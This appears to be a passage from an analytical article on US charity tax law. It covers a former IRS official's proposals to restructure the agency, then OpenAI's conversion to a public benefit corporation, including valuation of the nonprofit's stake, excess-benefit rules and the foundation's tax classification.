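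He gave two examples of the mismatch. The IRS assigns applications for exemption to revenue agents trained as accountants. That worked for soup kitchens and children's sports teams, he said, but many applications now involve people's religion and "their desires for a better world." The agency also scrutinizes small sums less. Groups with yearly receipts of $50,000 or less can generally use a short application, on the theory that they pose less risk. Owens said the theft of a small charity's entire $50,000 would hardly affect tax collection, but fraud in the nonprofit world "occurs in small amounts."

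In a paper then under review at the journal *Nonprofit Policy Forum*, Owens proposed dividing IRS enforcement into two sub-agencies, one for collecting tax and one for regulatory work such as overseeing charities. He also proposed moving the IRS's computer systems to a new part of the Treasury. Commissioners have repeatedly had to choose between paying for computers and hiring enforcement staff, and he thought Congress would fund the systems more reliably if they were outside the tax collector's budget.

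The argument for separating the expertise is stronger than the argument that doing so would improve oversight of charities. A regulator that raises almost no revenue could find it even harder than the IRS does to get money from Congress. A new sub-agency also would not, by itself, prevent an administration from pressuring charities it dislikes.

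## Owens and the debate over OpenAI's structure

Web and news searches under both forms of his name found no statement by Owens on OpenAI. The searches did not cover the archives of Tax Notes or the philanthropy press, so he may have commented there. His biography at Loeb & Loeb does not mention the company, and his February 2025 remarks to Reuters, as summarized by the firm, were about the structure of the IRS. On this evidence, he does not comment regularly on OpenAI, and his views on it cannot be inferred from his former IRS position or his clients.

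The dispute does turn on rules that his division interpreted and enforced, and other people have argued over them in public.

### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to build safe artificial intelligence that would benefit humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to help pay for developing its models, according to Fortune (2024). Profits for the subsidiary's investors were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit was also the general partner, so it could give the business direct instructions, as host Rob Wiblin explains in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, a podcast interview with nonprofit-law specialist Rose Chan Loui.

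In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control, a simpler structure of the kind investors generally prefer. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder, had sued OpenAI that August, accusing it of breaking an agreement to operate as a nonprofit. He also asked a federal court to block the conversion.

On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The San Francisco Foundation published what appears to be this petition, which alleged that OpenAI had failed to keep those assets dedicated to their charitable purpose and had violated the conditions of its federal tax exemption. On May 5, OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would stay in control (O'Brien and Beaty, *OpenAI's CEO just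 ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, 2025). Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and the law, and that the nonprofit had always overseen the business and would continue to.

OpenAI completed the recapitalization in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, and Microsoft received about 27%.

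After investigating for a year and a half, California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had won concessions that would keep charitable assets for their intended purpose, make safety a priority and keep OpenAI in California. A memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and his office sets out the conditions, one of which gave the foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics a year after the deal, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

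Musk's suit went to trial in the spring of 2026 and failed in May because the jury found that he had sued too late. As an opinion column in Townhall (2026) points out, the jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its commitment to remain a nonprofit. The verdict therefore did not resolve the tax questions.

### The price the nonprofit received

The nonprofit gave up valuable rights in the recapitalization, so the law required it to receive fair market value in return. A year earlier, its board chair, Bret Taylor, had promised in a statement carried by Fortune (2024) that in any restructuring the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake in the OpenAI for-profit." It eventually received shares worth about $130 billion, based on a valuation of $500 billion for the whole company.

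Even $130 billion could be too little, depending on what the nonprofit gave up. Its largest loss was the claim to all profits above the caps, which Wiblin and Chan Loui discussed when OpenAI announced its revised plan in May 2025. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, suggests that this claim might eventually have brought the nonprofit trillions of dollars.

Such a claim is hard to price. Suppose, for simplicity, that the caps totaled $1 trillion, so that investors and employees took the first $1 trillion of the company's value and the nonprofit took the rest.

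| Eventual value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | Nothing | $208 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The stock is worth much more to the nonprofit than the old claim if OpenAI becomes only a very large company, but much less if it becomes one of the most valuable businesses in history. If the chance of the $5 trillion outcome is 5%, the old claim is worth $200 billion on average and the stock $263 billion, so the nonprofit got a good deal. If the chance is 10%, the old claim is worth $400 billion and the stock only $317 billion. The two are equal at a chance of about 7%, and honest appraisers could easily disagree about the chance by more than these few percentage points.

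OpenAI has a good reply. If the caps scared off investors, the company would have had less money to build its models and a smaller chance of reaching $5 trillion. If keeping the caps would have cut that chance from 10% to 5%, the nonprofit would have been choosing between an old claim worth $200 billion and stock worth $317 billion, and a sensible seller would have taken the stock. Whether investors would have stayed away is a question of fact, and OpenAI had raised a great deal of money while the caps were in place.

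The example leaves out the value of control, the years of waiting before any profits arrive, and a further right the foundation received. OpenAI has said the foundation will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which restores some of what it would have earned from an enormous success.

In its first tax filing since the deal, the foundation valued its existing equity at about $140.2 billion and its rights to additional shares at about $26.8 billion as of December 31, 2025. Together they make up the $167 billion in assets that The New York Times reported on December 1, 2026, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The stake has probably grown in value since. At the $852 billion company valuation that Townhall gives, a 26% stake would be worth about $222 billion, assuming new shares had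 not diluted it.

The increase does not prove that the price was fair. Fair market value depends on what buyers and sellers could have known on the day of the deal. Also, a charity that sold half of a valuable asset for too little could still grow rich from the other half.

Some critics wanted a different organization to sell the nonprofit's assets, and at a higher price. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, argued that the attorneys general should make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit. According to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the coalition cited as a precedent Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit and moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. Blue Cross later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. An independent charity would have had good reason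 to bargain hard with OpenAI's investors, but the attorneys general accepted a deal in which much the same people governed both sides.

California's memorandum lists the conditions under which the state would not object. It is not a federal tax ruling, so the IRS could still examine the price.

### Gains by insiders and investors

A charity may own a profitable business, and outside investors may earn a return from it. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, told Fortune (2024) that charitable and profit-seeking motives "aren't necessarily mutually exclusive." He said a conflict between them is not a problem if the nonprofit's goal takes precedence, and he thought this was probably one reason that neither the IRS nor any attorney general had publicly challenged OpenAI. He said this in November, a month before OpenAI announced its plan to end nonprofit control. His argument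 supports the revised plan much better than the original one, because the original would have left the nonprofit unable to ensure that its goal took precedence.

The trial renewed attention to what Samuel Handwerger of the University of Maryland called the "old, sleepy rules" about who may profit from a charity. In the university's Smith School of Business article *Musk-OpenAI Trial Puts Nonprofit Law in Spotlight* (2026), he said the case centered on whether OpenAI's shift to a for-profit model with Microsoft had broken the rules on private benefit. The evidence against OpenAI included the 2017 diary of OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who wrote of the commitment to remain a nonprofit that "if three months later we're doing B-Corp then it was a lie." The entry is relevant to whether OpenAI misled its early donors, but it is much weaker evidence of private benefit, because an organization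 can break a promise to its donors and still receive a fair price for everything it sells.

Microsoft could owe tax on an excess benefit transaction only if it had substantial influence over the charity during the previous five years. It had the power to block the restructuring, according to Obsolete, and agreed to it in exchange for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion. A veto over one important transaction is some evidence of influence, though it falls well short of running the charity. If the IRS decided that Microsoft did have substantial influence, and a tenth of its stake was excess over the value of what it gave up, the initial tax on that $13.5 billion would be about $3.4 billion.

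OpenAI's executives and directors are clearer cases. The rules cover benefits a charity provides through a company it controls, so an executive's shares in the for-profit subsidiary count as pay. The executive's total pay must be reasonable for the work.

A charity's board can make such deals easier to defend. If directors without a conflict of interest approve a deal, rely on proper data about comparable prices or pay, and record their reasons at the time, the IRS must presume that the terms are fair unless it can show otherwise. The overlapping boards therefore matter legally because they raise doubts about whether the directors who approved a deal were free of conflicts. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said of the arrangement, "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here." For this presumption, however, directors' financial interests matter more than whether they sit on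 both boards. A director has a conflict if the deal affects his or her material financial interests, so the IRS would ask which directors held shares in the company or did business with it when they voted.

The reasoning in Revenue Ruling 98-15, on charities that give up control of a joint venture, applied fairly directly to OpenAI's old structure, a partnership in which the nonprofit was the general partner. It applies less directly now because tax law ordinarily treats a corporation, unlike a partnership, as separate from its owners. The public benefit corporation's activities are therefore not automatically the foundation's own. The change of form probably made the foundation's exemption safer, but it also made it more important whether the price was fair.

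The state attorneys general made nonprofit control part of the deal. The foundation holds a special "Class N" share that lets it control the company's board even if it sells its entire 26% stake. Bracy (2026) criticizes this feature in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* and argues that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, should now get involved. The share benefits the charity by letting it sell stock to pay for grants without losing its say over how OpenAI develops AI. But it protects the mission only if the directors who use it put the mission first. *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control without fulfilling their intent.

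The Midas Project, a watchdog group, filed a complaint about OpenAI with the IRS in July 2025, three months before the recapitalization. Taxpayer privacy law prevents the IRS from revealing whether it followed up. An opinion piece in GeekWire argues that the federal government should act now that the states have, because otherwise other AI companies may start as charities and convert in the same way. The IRS generally has three years after a charity files its return to impose the taxes on excess benefits, so a return filed in late 2026 would leave the October 2025 deal open to these taxes until late 2029. Musk's delay in suing does not affect that deadline.

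### Public charity or private foundation

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity for tax purposes. OpenAI filed its 2024 return on Form 990, which private foundations may not use, and The New York Times also described the foundation as "not private."

A private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of the value of its investments each year. On $167 billion, that would be about $8.4 billion. In 2025 the OpenAI nonprofit awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, about 0.5% of that amount. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because the nonprofit began the year with only about $14 million and didn't receive its new shares until October. It has since hired more staff and set out priorities that include disease research and reducing the harms of AI. But the tax rules for public charities would not require it to pay out 5% in 2026 or any later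 year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

The limits on owning businesses could be even more disruptive. A private foundation and its insiders together may generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. If the OpenAI Foundation's votes matched its 26% stake, it would have to give up at least six percentage points, worth about $32 billion at the end of 2025, and more if its directors also owned shares. Classifying it as a private foundation would therefore get more money to charities but weaken its control over the company, which many of OpenAI's critics also want it to keep.

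These critics worry that no outsider can hold the foundation accountable. Orson Aguilar, a leader of Eyes on OpenAI, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk." Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. A payout rule would address only part of Aguilar's complaint, because it would force the foundation to spend money but would not make its board more independent.

An organization usually qualifies as a public charity by getting at least a third of its support from the public over five years. Gifts from any one private donor generally count as public only up to 2% of total support. If a charity's support over the period is $100 million and one donor gave $50 million of it, only $2 million of that gift counts. That threshold is hard to meet for an organization with a few very rich backers, although charities that get at least 10% of their support from the public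 and actively seek more can use a more lenient test.

The foundation's large shareholding does not by itself count against it, because neither an increase in the stock's value nor the gain from selling it is "support" under the test. Dividends are support, however, so large dividends could be a problem. If the foundation received $1 billion in dividends and $50 million in gifts over five years, public support would be less than 5% of the total even if all the gifts counted as public, and the foundation would fail even the lenient test. It would then have to qualify as a public charity on some other basis or accept the payout requirement and the limit on its OpenAI stock.
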